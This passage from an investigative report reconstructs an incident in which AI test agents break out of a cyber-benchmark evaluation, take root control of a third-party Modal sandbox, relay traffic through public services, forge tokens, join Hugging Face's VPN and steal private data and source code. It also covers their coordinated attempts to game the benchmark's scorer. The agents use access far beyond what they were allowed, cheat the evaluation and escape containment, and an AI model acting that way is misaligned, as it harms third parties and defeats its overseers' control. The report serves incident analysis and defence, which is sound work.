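Hugging Face wrote that it retrieved "some of the agent logs" from the sandbox during its "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion". It doesn't explain in the summary what the counter-intervention involved or who gave it access. ZenML's summary lists shutting down the outside sandbox "with vendor cooperation" among Hugging Face's countermeasures. The vendor was presumably Modal, though the word could also mean the customer. This is the only known sign that either of them helped to end the attack. Modal mentions no such help in its note, and a company could agree to shut down a sandbox without handing over any logs.

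The logs go back to 9 July, but a single Modal sandbox can run for only 24 hours, so a container running on 13 July would not have held its own records from four days earlier. The older logs must have come from something that lasted longer, such as the application's submission history, records that Modal kept or notes that the agents had saved elsewhere. If they came from the application or Modal, somebody with proper access probably helped to retrieve them.

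Hugging Face may not have needed help, however. The application was open to anyone, so Hugging Face's staff could have entered the same way the agents did. They might also have reached the sandbox through the company's own private network, which the agents had connected it to on the night of 12 July. The word "counter-intervention" suggests something more active than asking a cloud provider for its records, but the public evidence doesn't settle how Hugging Face got in. It acted fairly quickly, and in its first notice, on 16 July, it already reported having dissected the attack largely with its own AI.

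Hugging Face wrote that each short-lived environment started from scratch, probably referring to the customer's sandboxes. According to ZenML's summary, each new sandbox had a random machine name, and the agents had to download their tools again. Hugging Face could see such names because it took its logs from the customer's side. If it did mean the customer's sandboxes, the agents worked in a series of containers, although both companies write as if there had been only one.

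The logs may also be incomplete because the agents had root access in the containers and could have changed or deleted any records there. Their activities on 13 July included "cleanup", according to noze. The figure of 17,600 actions is therefore best read as a minimum.

### The takeover on 9 July

The table below sets out the main events in the sandbox, along with the first theft of Hugging Face's secrets.

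| Time (UTC) | OpenAI | Hugging Face's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | | First recovered action |
| 9 July, 03:32 | Agents share access details on the message board | |
| 9 July, 04:01 | | First command with root access, according to noze |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents first run code in the sandbox | |
| 9 July, 11:34 | First confirmed root access, one command at a time | |
| 9 July, 20:16 | Two agents have an interactive root shell | |
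| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's server first discloses secrets | |
| 12 July, 09:50 | Agents start scanning private datasets from the sandbox | |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Sandbox joins Hugging Face's private network | |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents copy source code through that network | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | | Last recovered action |

By OpenAI's timing, the agents took almost five hours to get from the shared instructions to running code, another three to confirm that they had root access, and nearly nine more to open a shell. The total of just under 17 hours is surprisingly long for an application built to run strangers' code, especially since the agents had what OpenAI calls a "full exploitation recipe" from the start.

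Connecting to the sandbox may have been harder than controlling it. A shell needs a channel that continuously carries commands in and results out. The agents had no direct internet connection, so they had to build this channel out of intermediaries. OpenAI's entry for 08:46, sixteen minutes after the first code run, marks the start of large-scale relaying through the company's package repository. The entry for 20:16 records that the shell and its "relay transport" had been confirmed. It seems likely that the agents spent much of the day on the connection.

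According to ZenML's summary, the application accepted C programs and ran them against target software, such as the database program SQLite. The agents sometimes put their commands inside a submitted program, which the application was meant to run. They also used command injection, hiding commands in a field meant for a file's location. Bubna had said in July that the customer's code was vulnerable, and by this account he was literally correct, because the application had a programming flaw as well as a missing login. The flaw may not have mattered much, since the agents could run commands without it.

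Hugging Face's record starts six hours before OpenAI's first code run and about an hour before the message with the instructions. According to noze, the agents were running commands as root by 04:01, 29 minutes after the message and seven and a half hours before OpenAI's first confirmed root access. The first of those commands checked the account's rights and the file systems attached to the container. Intruders usually start with such a check, whether or not they mean to look for a way out of the container, so it is not evidence of an attempted escape.

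OpenAI describes the root access at 11:34 as "first confirmed", so there may have been earlier access that it could not confirm. It does not qualify the time of the first code run, 08:30, in the same way, and the two records conflict on that point. The conflict is smaller at 02:28, because Hugging Face also counts submissions as actions, and an agent might have submitted a harmless program or failed to get its code to run. According to noze, code was certainly running at 04:01.

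A mistake in converting time zones seems unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because it would usually move events by a whole number of hours. The gaps between the root command at 04:01 and OpenAI's two later entries are four hours 29 minutes and seven hours 33 minutes. The records also give the same date for the sandbox joining Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face may instead have mistaken somebody else's activity for the agents', since anyone could use the application and its logs might well have included the customer's own submissions. That could explain an ordinary submission at 02:28 better than it explains a root command half an hour after agents had posted instructions for taking over the application.

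Hugging Face's earlier times are probably right. An agent must have tested the application before posting full instructions for exploiting it, so there was likely some activity before 03:32. Hugging Face also had logs from where the code ran, while OpenAI was investigating from the other end of a long chain of relays. OpenAI's table may have missed the first few hours.

### The wait before the break-in

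The agents first obtained secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, about 44 hours after OpenAI's first code run. If the agents had root access by 04:01 on 9 July, the gap was more than 48 hours.

noze describes the agents' 1,135 actions on 10 July as low-volume reconnaissance. According to ZenML, the agents used code-search sites and Hugging Face's public interface to look up names they could see in their own environment. OpenAI reports that at 09:41 that day, an agent found 14 working access keys belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset on the site and shared them on the message board. The keys allowed agents to upload material in those users' names.

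The break-in itself was much faster. At 03:12 on 11 July, according to OpenAI, agents built a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's server reveal its secrets. They uploaded it at 04:35 and had the secrets three minutes later. The shell on Modal had been ready for more than a day by then, so the agents seem to have been delayed because they lacked a weakness to exploit at Hugging Face, not because of any difficulty in the sandbox.

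Both companies say this attack ran from the sandbox, and they are probably right, particularly as Hugging Face had the sandbox logs. But OpenAI's table has no dated event inside the customer's container between 20:16 on 9 July and 09:50 on 12 July, a gap of more than 61 hours that includes the entire break-in. A reader therefore cannot trace each of the decisive steps from the container to Hugging Face's servers.

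The timing of the attack's end fits better. Hugging Face counted roughly two and a half days of activity inside its systems, and just under 58 hours, or about 2.4 days, passed between OpenAI's first disclosure of secrets and Hugging Face's last recovered action.

### How the agents used the sandbox

Hugging Face calls the sandbox a "control, staging, and egress base". The agents could use it to direct the attack, store the tools and files they needed, and reach the rest of the internet.

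Without the sandbox, agents in OpenAI's test environment depended on awkward workarounds. OpenAI describes one in which an agent packed a small web page into a very long web address and had a public screenshot service open it. The page fetched information from elsewhere and displayed it, and the agent read it from the screenshot. This could retrieve a password but would be a slow way to explore a company's network. The customer's container was an ordinary computer, and ZenML notes that it came with standard network tools.

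Once the agents could run commands at Hugging Face, from the afternoon of 11 July, they rarely needed a direct connection between the sandbox and the compromised servers because they could pass messages through well-known websites. They installed a small program on the servers that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new instructions every five seconds and uploaded the results there for agents in the sandbox to collect. For other messages they used a public service that records incoming web requests, where noze counts more than a hundred single-use addresses.

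Agents also used the container for "sharing capabilities or data with other agent runs", according to OpenAI. Runs of the test were meant to be isolated from one another, but an agent could leave a tool or a result in the container for agents in other runs to retrieve. Most of the known sharing took place on the message board in OpenAI's package repository, so the container was at most a secondary channel.

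The Modal customer's sandbox was the agents' main base, but the attack did not depend on it at every step. Hugging Face wrote that the agents used the sandbox as their base "for the entire campaign". That is probably a little too strong, because Hugging Face recovered its logs from the sandbox and would have seen the activity there most clearly. OpenAI describes other agents that reached Hugging Face's data through the package repository and the screenshot service. At 05:04 on 11 July, less than half an hour after the first theft, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on the message board, where others could use them by another route. Requests sent by such routes would have appeared to Hugging Face to come from unrelated web services.

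### The private file and the private network

By 12 July the agents had taken a signing key from Hugging Face. Its internal services accepted access tokens signed with this key, so the agents could now forge them. At 09:50 they confirmed that a forged token worked on an internal storage system. They then started what OpenAI calls a "full dataset scan" from the container on Modal. OpenAI does not say how many datasets the scan covered.

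In the following hours, an agent in the container used a forged token to download the 731 MB private CyberGym file. At 17:28 an agent downloaded the same file again, to OpenAI's test environment through the package repository. OpenAI says only that the first download, on Modal, came "a few hours earlier". The agents may have wanted the file where they were working on the test, and downloading it again may have been easier than moving it out of the container. The agent that made the second download may also not have known about the first.

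Agents also downloaded a larger archive of private CyberGym material, 16 MB in size, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public Hugging Face dataset. OpenAI does not connect this archive with Modal. The known records do not establish whether it contained answers to the test or whether any agent managed to use it.

At 22:59 on 12 July, agents gave the Modal customer's sandbox a much closer connection to Hugging Face by installing virtual private network (VPN) software and enrolling the sandbox in Hugging Face's VPN. The VPN links the company's machines as though they were in one building and admits only devices with a valid key. Agents had extracted a key at 20:18 on 11 July. According to noze, they used one about an hour later to enrol a compromised machine already inside Hugging Face.

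When the attack began, the sandbox had "no direct network path" to Hugging Face's cluster, as the company had said, but the VPN later gave it a route into the company's internal network. noze reports that the sandbox reached 181 enrolled devices, using a key meant for automated software-building systems, but does not say that the agents took over all of them.

Judging by what they did next, the agents enrolled the sandbox in the VPN mainly to get source code. Hugging Face restricted network access to its code repositories, so stolen credentials alone were not enough. OpenAI writes that enrolling the sandbox let the agents bypass these restrictions. They listed every repository their credentials could open, and less than two hours later, at 00:50 on 13 July, they were copying code. OpenAI counts four private repositories in all. The agents uploaded a bundle of the code to Hugging Face's own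 cloud storage, and at 00:54 they began taking a larger set of data, including the complete history of one repository.

The agents very likely copied the code through the Modal sandbox, though OpenAI does not say so outright. OpenAI says the download went through a tunnel in Hugging Face's VPN, and noze describes the same kind of tunnel running in the sandbox. This is also the clearest case of the agents using the sandbox to get something they could not get over the public internet, since Hugging Face's restrictions would have applied to a request from an ordinary address.

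The last recovered action came about 13 hours later, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. METR (2026) reports that the attack wound down after many agents' runs had ended on 12 July. Hugging Face's daily counts show a similar decline. But agents stole the source code after midnight, so those still running could still do serious harm.

### The other account, at Organization 1

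From 9 to 13 July, the agents also kept attack files, stolen credentials and responses from other web services in a user's account at Organization 1. This account is distinct from the sandbox.

Organization 1 stores software packages and container images. The agents found the user's leaked credentials in an archive of a public text-sharing site at 18:14 on 9 July and uploaded their first image 45 minutes later. With these credentials, they didn't need to exploit any software to get in.

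The Organization 1 account also let the agents do much less than the sandbox did. They could use it to store a file and make it available for download, but OpenAI does not describe them running commands there. This is why Hugging Face calls the sandbox a launchpad, while OpenAI calls the account a "storage and staging location".

The agents used some of what they stored at Organization 1 to attack OpenAI itself. They tried to replace OpenAI's trusted CyberGym container image with one from there. On 13 July they also stored a software package there. Once the repository had fetched it, the package let them run code on the repository and steal the key it used to sign access tokens. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the Modal sandbox in either attack.

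One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol also used the Organization 1 credentials, to add a label to an existing set of images.

The account later helped the two companies discover that they were investigating the same attack. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the account and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face told OpenAI that the Organization 1 account and the network name of OpenAI's package repository had turned up in its investigation. It has not said where it found them, though the sandbox logs are an obvious candidate.

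The credentials, the account and the network name are good evidence that the companies' records describe the same agents, because the companies collected them separately, before either had published a detailed chronology. Their later reports also agree, but that is weaker evidence because by then each company could read what the other had written.

### One agent or several

In its description of the takeover, OpenAI says that "one internal-only research agent" exploited the application on Modal and then got a root shell, but in its table of events it attributes the shell to two agents. Hugging Face refers to "the agent" throughout, as if a single attacker had carried out everything from the first submission to the theft of the source code.

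Both parts of OpenAI's report could be true if one agent made the first break-in and a second joined it to build the shell. The main text may also have been simplified. In either case, more than one agent could have used the application, since its access details were on a shared message board. Redwood Research describes a multi-day attack that OpenAI's agents coordinated on that board. Hugging Face's use of the singular is best read as shorthand for multiple agents.

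It would be hard to tell from the sandbox logs how many agents used the container over the five days. A log usually identifies the account that ran a command, and here the account was root. Two agents working in the same container would look much like one agent that kept switching approaches. OpenAI has the agents' transcripts and could work out the number, but it has not published a figure.

A third collection of evidence has the same problem. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, examined files from two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had left tools, results and stolen data. HiddenLayer had found the repositories during its own monitoring and retrieved 510 of their 544 items. The files date from 17:01 on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July, when the agents were gaining control of more of Hugging Face's systems.

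The files contain a lot of repeated work. The agents wrote the same login procedure at least three times, and ran one exploit against six copies of a program within six minutes, with identical results. Four background processes, each using a different repository, ran on one machine at once. HiddenLayer suggests that several copies of a model may have been working in parallel, or that the agents may have lost their memory whenever a sandbox reset, but it could not tell which from the files.

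HiddenLayer's work, done without data from Hugging Face or OpenAI, supports Hugging Face's account of 11 July. It adds little about the sandbox on Modal, because the files start two days after the takeover and contain no trace of the agents' first entry into Hugging Face. HiddenLayer also found tools for searching disk backups and trying to access a database, which went well beyond what a search for test answers would need. It did not try to infer a motive from these tools and left that question to the outside assessments then under way.

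## What the agents' transcripts show about motive

The best evidence of the agents' motives is in their transcripts, which include the reasoning each agent wrote down as it worked. The sandbox logs record only what the agents did. OpenAI has not published the transcripts, but it let three outside researchers study them: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, whereas Hugging Face had thought the agents wanted the answers. The researchers wrote much less about the sandbox on Modal.

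### How the researchers worked

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and 16 August. They first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, including mentions of the staging ground on Modal. These contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts of agents that had used the message board. The two sets overlapped and together included about 1,300 transcripts. As a check, the researchers picked 100 board messages at random and found the agent behind 99 of them. They also had the contents of the main message board, where agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

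Three people could not read this much in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but took a while to notice some of the model's errors. They also found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

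OpenAI redacted non-public information and let the researchers quote no more than thirty passages of reasoning verbatim, so they paraphrased the rest. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The paraphrasing still makes the Modal episode harder to interpret. For example, where the sandbox is described as "customer-deployed" in a paraphrased thought, the description may be the researchers' rather than the agent's.

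### Agents with unsolvable tasks

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had tasks they could not solve honestly.

One of them was the agent that founded the main board and called itself PHASEONE10841. Its task was to exploit a flaw in a program that discarded the affected output without using it, so the flaw could never reveal the flag. While probing the package repository, the agent noticed that other agents were using it too. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas. More than 50 agents were on the board within a few hours.

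According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and that tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, including at most about 15 of the 700 that some model had solved.

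The figure has two possible explanations. One is that agents with unsolvable tasks had more reason to cheat. The other is that they ran longer, while agents with easier tasks could finish before they found the board. OpenAI reports that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, which fits both explanations. Either way, the board filled with agents that had time left and no honest way to finish, and an outside computer was useful to almost any of them.

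### How the sandbox became shared property

METR mentions Modal in about a dozen places, mostly in passing, and the researchers write that they did not study the hacking of the customer's sandbox in detail. They do not identify the agent that found the application or the agents that built tools on it. They report that agents "built and maintained shared tools" for reaching the internet through the sandbox, and used the sandbox for online research before using it against Hugging Face.

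Access spread through the instructions on the board. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 also passed its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The notes mentioned that reconnaissance of the Modal customer's sandbox was under way, and the new agent decided to coordinate with its predecessor. It became one of the main organisers on the board and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, some about the sandbox.

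In later messages, agents treat access to the sandbox as something ordinary. One agent congratulates another on connecting the sandbox to Hugging Face's private network, says that it also has "ModalRoot", and asks for instructions. A third agent offers to help after seeing the same news. These messages probably date from the evening of 12 July, when the sandbox joined the network. If the first agent was telling the truth, its message fits OpenAI's record of two agents with a root shell there. The package repository also contained millions of entries that were not messages, and the researchers suspect that some were commands on their way to the sandbox.

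Agents shared much more than the sandbox. METR found that they usually shared their discoveries even when doing so had no clear benefit to their own tasks, and often wrote of helping their "peers" or the "collective". The research prototype had been trained to work in a team using an official tool, and OpenAI believes this training carried over to improvised channels. An agent also lost little by sharing the sandbox, since it could pass on the instructions and keep using it.

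The agents lost access to the sandbox on 13 July. METR writes that Hugging Face contacted Modal to have them locked out, which supports ZenML's less specific mention of a cooperating vendor. METR does not give its source for this claim, and it relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the attack. If the claim is correct, Modal knew that something was wrong with this customer's sandbox about two weeks before Bubna spoke to Reuters.

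### Whether any agent considered the owner

In the published excerpts, no agent asks whether it may use the Modal customer's sandbox. The closest example is an agent that realised the sandbox had access to email credentials and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It wondered whether this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get access) and asked the board for "CONSENT or VETO". Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first one obeyed.

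The veto protected the person who would have received the email, but in the passages METR quotes, neither agent objected to using the sandbox or credentials found through it. They knew they were using something they had broken into, because the first agent's reasoning refers to the "exploited Modal". The vetoing agent also has the same name as the agent that found Hugging Face users' keys and built the first dataset that made Hugging Face's servers leak secrets.

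Neither Modal nor OpenAI has mentioned the email credentials, and METR does not say whose they were. If they belonged to the customer, the agents could have sent messages in the customer's name.

On the board, "owner" usually meant the agent in charge of a job. Agents could place a "hold" on shared equipment to stop others from interfering with it, and some treated these rules as the limit of what they were allowed to do. The agents had no right to give each other permission to explore credentials for an unnamed cloud service, but one agent that had them reasoned, in METR's paraphrase, that it was free to do so because no other agent had placed a hold.

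Agents showed more awareness of ownership when they discussed Hugging Face. One noted that its user had authorised only the target server. Another accepted that attacking outside infrastructure was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same, reasoning that would also have applied to the sandbox. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to any of the misconduct, but none did. METR reports no agent that considered warning Modal or its customer, though the researchers did not examine this part closely and may have missed one.

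### The solutions or the scorer

Hugging Face believed that the entire intrusion was an attempt to "steal the test solutions", and presented this as an inference in the summary that Schneier quotes. The company had the agents' commands but not their reasoning. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. That behavior would fit a search for almost any kind of information.

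OpenAI also said in July that its models had been seeking solutions. In August it acknowledged that agents had tried to deceive the scorer, but it still described the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to find or steal solutions. OpenAI therefore changed its account less than METR did, although iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* presents the new motive as a change of story in both August reports.

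METR's case rests on the fact that agents on the board could already produce the flag for any of their tasks. Within an hour of the board's founding, an agent suggested that ExploitGym calculated each flag from details of the task and a default secret value. Another agent captured a real flag and confirmed that it matched the calculation. The researchers write in their summary that agents had this universal cheat within four hours.

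The agents did not think the calculated flags would be enough, because they expected the AI reviewer in the published version of ExploitGym to fail anyone who had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not included this review in its version of the test, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they tried to find out how the scorer worked, and hoped to learn this from records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face.

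The researchers had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for new arrivals, on the morning of 11 July. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 66 more broadly in shared infrastructure or credentials. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they found the two motives hard to separate. An agent might want a record of an earlier run for the solution in it, or for clues about how the scorer had graded it.

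METR and Redwood put the point more strongly to the press. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes them as saying that the agents could already generate every answer and attacked mainly to learn how to trick the scorer. But a flag is only proof of success. A reference solution, meaning a working attack through the intended flaw, would still have been valuable because it would have satisfied the review the agents feared. It could not have helped with an impossible task, however, and most of the tasks on the board had never been solved by any model.

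METR is therefore probably right about most of the agents, and it had access to their reasoning, which Hugging Face did not. But Hugging Face's explanation still fits a substantial minority of them.

### Why the agents took the sandbox on 9 July

Both explanations concern an attack that began two days after the agents took over the sandbox, and neither explains the takeover especially well. The agents' instructions for exploiting the application appeared on the board about four and a half hours after PHASEONE10841's first message. By then the agents had probably just confirmed that they could calculate flags, so they had little reason to seize a computer to steal them. They also had not yet turned most of their effort to the scorer. METR found that agents worked mainly on valid solutions to their tasks in the board's early hours, and that attempts to trick the scorer made up a majority of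 messages only by 10 July.

The handover notes are also evidence against the idea that agents took the sandbox to study the scorer. In METR's paraphrase, PHASEONE10841 reported that someone had already inspected the source code of a "controller", and that the work on the Modal customer's sandbox was unrelated. The controller was presumably part of the system running the agents' own test. If so, at least one leading agent had concluded that the sandbox was not connected to that system, and the others kept using the sandbox anyway.

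A simpler explanation is that the agents wanted better access to the internet. They could already reach it through OpenAI's package repository, but METR describes the sandbox as more convenient. OpenAI told the researchers that the sandbox could run scripts, send requests with login details and return the results, while the repository's functions were often too limited. An agent trying to exploit a known flaw might want to download another version of the software or read about how others had attacked it. Such access would have been useful whether the agent meant to solve its task or cheat.

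Some agents had already shown interest in Hugging Face on 8 July, when they asked on the board for public test material stored there. At about 08:00 the next day, PHASEONE10841 found a restricted Hugging Face dataset of CyberGym runs by the AI model GLM-5 and asked whether anyone had credentials to open it. The instructions for the sandbox had appeared more than four hours earlier, and no agent found working credentials until 10 July. Hugging Face then rejected some agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, which made a computer elsewhere more useful.

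The agents probably took over the customer's sandbox for general access to the internet and later found that they could use it against Hugging Face. The reasoning of the agent that posted the instructions would be better evidence of their motive, but neither OpenAI nor METR has published it.

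## The controls available and who was responsible for them

The customer's settings on Modal determined whether strangers could run code in its sandbox and what that code could reach. Modal explains these settings in its documentation, which it revised several times in the second half of 2026. Versions of three relevant pages from 7 June, a month before the takeover, are therefore better evidence than the current pages of what a customer could have known in July.

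### How Modal isolates sandboxes

Ordinary containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine they run on. Programs send the kernel requests, known as system calls, to open a file or use the network. A flaw in how the kernel handles these requests can let a program escape its container, as happened on OpenAI's own network on 19 July.

Modal puts another layer between the sandbox and the machine's kernel. According to the June version of Modal's *Networking and security*, its sandboxes ran on gVisor, isolation software from Google. Its developers call it an "application kernel", meaning an ordinary program that does a kernel's work. When code in the sandbox makes a system call, gVisor handles it instead of passing it to the machine's real kernel. gVisor makes some system calls of its own, but Modal's *Run untrusted code safely* says it may use only about 68 kinds,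 out of the several hundred that Linux offers. An agent with root access in the customer's sandbox therefore controlled only gVisor's imitation of Linux. To escape, it would have needed a flaw in gVisor, and probably another in the kernel behind it.

This makes it more plausible that Modal's platform stayed intact. The exploit that worked at OpenAI attacked the host's kernel and would probably have failed inside gVisor. Modal also wrote in June that automated test applications continuously checked the isolation between workloads. But all this describes how the platform was designed, not what happened in July, and gVisor can have flaws like any other software.

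Modal also restricts sandboxes within the customer's own workspace. Unlike Functions, which customers normally use to run their own code, sandboxes cannot use the workspace's other resources by default. Root access in the sandbox should therefore not have let the agents open the customer's stored files or start new machines, unless the customer had left a key in it.

Modal added an option to run a sandbox in a virtual machine with its own kernel on 28 September, according to its *Python SDK Release Notes*. gVisor remained the default.

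### How an endpoint becomes public

Modal's statement that unauthenticated traffic is "never the default" is accurate for sandboxes, which accept no incoming connections until the customer opens a port or creates an access token. But the customer's application apparently had an endpoint in front of its sandbox, and Modal's established type of endpoint was public by default.

Modal calls this type a Web Function. A developer adds a line to some Python code, and Modal gives the code a web address. According to the June version of Modal's *Proxy Auth Tokens*, anyone on the internet could use that address unless the developer set `requires_proxy_auth=True`. With that setting, Modal would reject any request that lacked a valid pair of keys. A developer who copied the simplest example on the page would have created an address open to anyone, perhaps without thinking about it.

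Modal has not said which type of endpoint the customer used. On 23 June it introduced two types that require authentication by default, Servers and Endpoints, but these were about two weeks old when the agents took over the application. The customer could also have opened a port on the sandbox itself, which would have given it a public address and left any login check to the customer's program. A Web Function seems most likely, because it was the established type and because Modal's note describes the endpoint separately from the sandbox. If so, the note omits the most important default, which is that Web Functions do not require authentication.

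Modal's login check is separate from any check in the customer's own code. The customer could have left Modal's check off and still required a CyberGym key for some functions. That would fit the theory that the application was partly protected.

By 1 December, workspace managers could block all deployments with unauthenticated web addresses, according to Modal's *Proxy Tokens*. A 26 June version does not mention this option, so Modal probably added it later, though not necessarily because of the incident. Web Functions were still public by default in December.

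### Outbound access and monitoring

Sandboxes could make outbound connections unless the customer restricted them. In June, a customer could cut off all network access with one setting or list the address ranges that a sandbox was allowed to contact. On 9 June, Modal added the option to list permitted domain names and began recording blocked attempts in the application's logs. All these controls were available a month before the takeover, but the customer had to turn them on. Outbound access was still open by default in November, according to a later version of Modal's *Networking and security*.

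Modal's default of open outbound access was normal for the industry. E2B's *Internet access* describes outbound access as on by default, and Vercel gives its sandboxes unrestricted internet access unless the customer limits it. Open access is convenient because coding agents often need to download software. But safer defaults were possible. Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)* describes default limits that depend on the customer's tier, and Docker's *Default security posture* describes sandboxes on a developer's own computer that block nearly all outbound traffic unless a rule allows it.

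Modal's monitoring tools would have shown the customer the amount of activity in a sandbox more readily than its purpose. According to Modal's *Product Updates* (2026), the company added a timeline of each sandbox, from creation to termination, in January 2026. It kept logs for one day on its cheapest plan and for 30 days on the next plan up. But when Modal added a new way to retrieve sandbox logs in August, it noted that it stored logs only from a sandbox's main process, so a shell that the agents had started separately might have left no trace in them. Modal's June pages on networking and security do not mention any record of the connections a sandbox makes.

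Modal kept the inputs and outputs of Web Functions for up to seven days. If the customer used a Web Function, this could explain how Hugging Face recovered submissions from 9 July, even though a sandbox lasts 24 hours at most. In June, Modal promised never to access these inputs and outputs, so the customer would presumably have had to supply them. To detect the attack, Modal could have watched for unusual traffic, but its promise prevented it from reading what people submitted.

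### What each recommendation would have stopped

Modal's note recommends four precautions for programs open to the internet. The table shows how each would have affected four stages of the agents' activity.

| Precaution | First code run | Relaying | 731 MB download | Joining Hugging Face's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Blocked, unless a key had leaked | Blocked, unless a key had leaked | Blocked, unless a key had leaked | Blocked, unless a key had leaked |
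| Allowlist of visitors' addresses | Blocked, if it covered the endpoint | Blocked, if it covered the endpoint | Blocked, if it covered the endpoint | Blocked, if it covered the endpoint |
| Limited outbound access | Not blocked | Mostly or fully blocked | Blocked, unless Hugging Face was a permitted destination | Blocked |
| Treating input as untrusted | Not blocked | Depends on the limits chosen | Depends on the limits chosen | Depends on the limits chosen |

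Authentication would have stopped the agents earliest. With Modal's own check turned on, their requests would not have reached the customer's code, so they could not have exploited its command injection flaw. But the check only works if the keys stay secret. The agents found other people's credentials in public places twice that week, and they already had a CyberGym key for this application. If the customer's Modal keys had also been exposed, the agents could have logged in.

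An address allowlist would have been harder to get around, because a stolen key would not work from an unlisted address. The agents' requests came through OpenAI's package repository or public web services, which the customer would have had little reason to permit. But the filter Modal added in May covers direct connections to a sandbox, and would not have covered requests to a Web Function that then passed code to the sandbox. For those, the customer would have had to check addresses in its own program. Allowlists are also awkward for researchers whose agents run on cloud machines with changing addresses.

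A service meant for the public can't use either of these controls, but it can still limit outbound access. With that limit in place, the agents could still have submitted programs, discovered that they ran as root and read whatever the container held, but they could not have used the container to forward requests, download the private file or join Hugging Face's network. Their interactive shell probably also depended on an outbound connection, and without it they would have had to go back to one command per submission.

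Legitimate users might not have noticed if the sandbox's network had been turned off. The application compiled programs, ran them and returned the output, which doesn't require internet access. Developers can start a command in a Modal sandbox and read its output through Modal's own interface, so the endpoint could have returned results without the sandbox's network. The agents would still have had a remote computer for testing exploits, but it would have been much less useful as a base for attacking other companies.

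Turning the network off completely would have been safer than allowing a few destinations. The customer might have wanted to permit Hugging Face, which hosts some CyberGym material, but much of the attack went through Hugging Face's public website and would still have been possible. Modal's domain filter checks the name of the site but not the page requested or the data sent, so it cannot distinguish downloading a benchmark from uploading a malicious dataset. The customer could have avoided this problem by copying the benchmark files into the sandbox's image in advance.

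OpenAI had a similar weakness. It says that its outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, but that the agent then got out through the package repository, which it was allowed to contact.

The customer had already followed the fourth recommendation in part, by running submitted code in a sandbox. It could have repaired the command injection flaw, but ordinary submissions would still have run the agents' code. Removing root access would have made it harder to install software but would not have prevented ordinary outbound connections. Keeping credentials out of the container would have protected the email account that METR mentions, if its credentials belonged to the customer. Modal's default time limit of five minutes would have forced the agents to keep rebuilding their shell, but the customer's actual limit is unknown.

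### Whether the attack depended on this sandbox

Closing the endpoint would not have cut the agents off from the internet, because they would still have had OpenAI's package repository, public web services and leaked credentials. The second download of the 731 MB file, for example, went through the repository.

The agents could also have built a replacement. On 26 May, six weeks before the attack, agents in unrelated research at OpenAI found six exposed keys belonging to Hugging Face users. They needed only one of the keys to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service, and they sent a Google search through it five minutes after deploying it.

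The initial break-in at Hugging Face may not have required the Modal sandbox either, since an agent with a leaked key could have uploaded the malicious dataset and sent the request from elsewhere.

Stealing the source code would have been harder without the sandbox, because it required a computer that could run VPN software and stay connected. The agents might have managed with the compromised Hugging Face machine they had already enrolled, but they evidently found the outside sandbox useful. The theft came so late in the attack that even a delay of half a day might have prevented it.

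Closing the endpoint or restricting its outbound access would probably have slowed the attack and might have protected the source code, but it probably would not have prevented the break-in. The agents relied heavily on the sandbox, but they had enough time and alternatives to do much of the same damage without it.

### OpenAI, the customer and Modal

OpenAI bears most of the responsibility because it ran the agents and had warnings before they reached Modal. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package repository to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that it wasn't necessary to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to the repository, and took it offline. It rebuilt the repository, fixed the known flaws and resumed security tests on 7 July.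 Agents reached the internet again the next day.

OpenAI wrote that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That might still have been too late for Modal's customer, because the agents had their root shell about 32 hours before that breach.

The customer is responsible for leaving the application open and, apparently, for leaving its outbound access unrestricted. These are common mistakes, and both settings may have been Modal's defaults. But the customer was running strangers' code, so it had more reason than most to check them.

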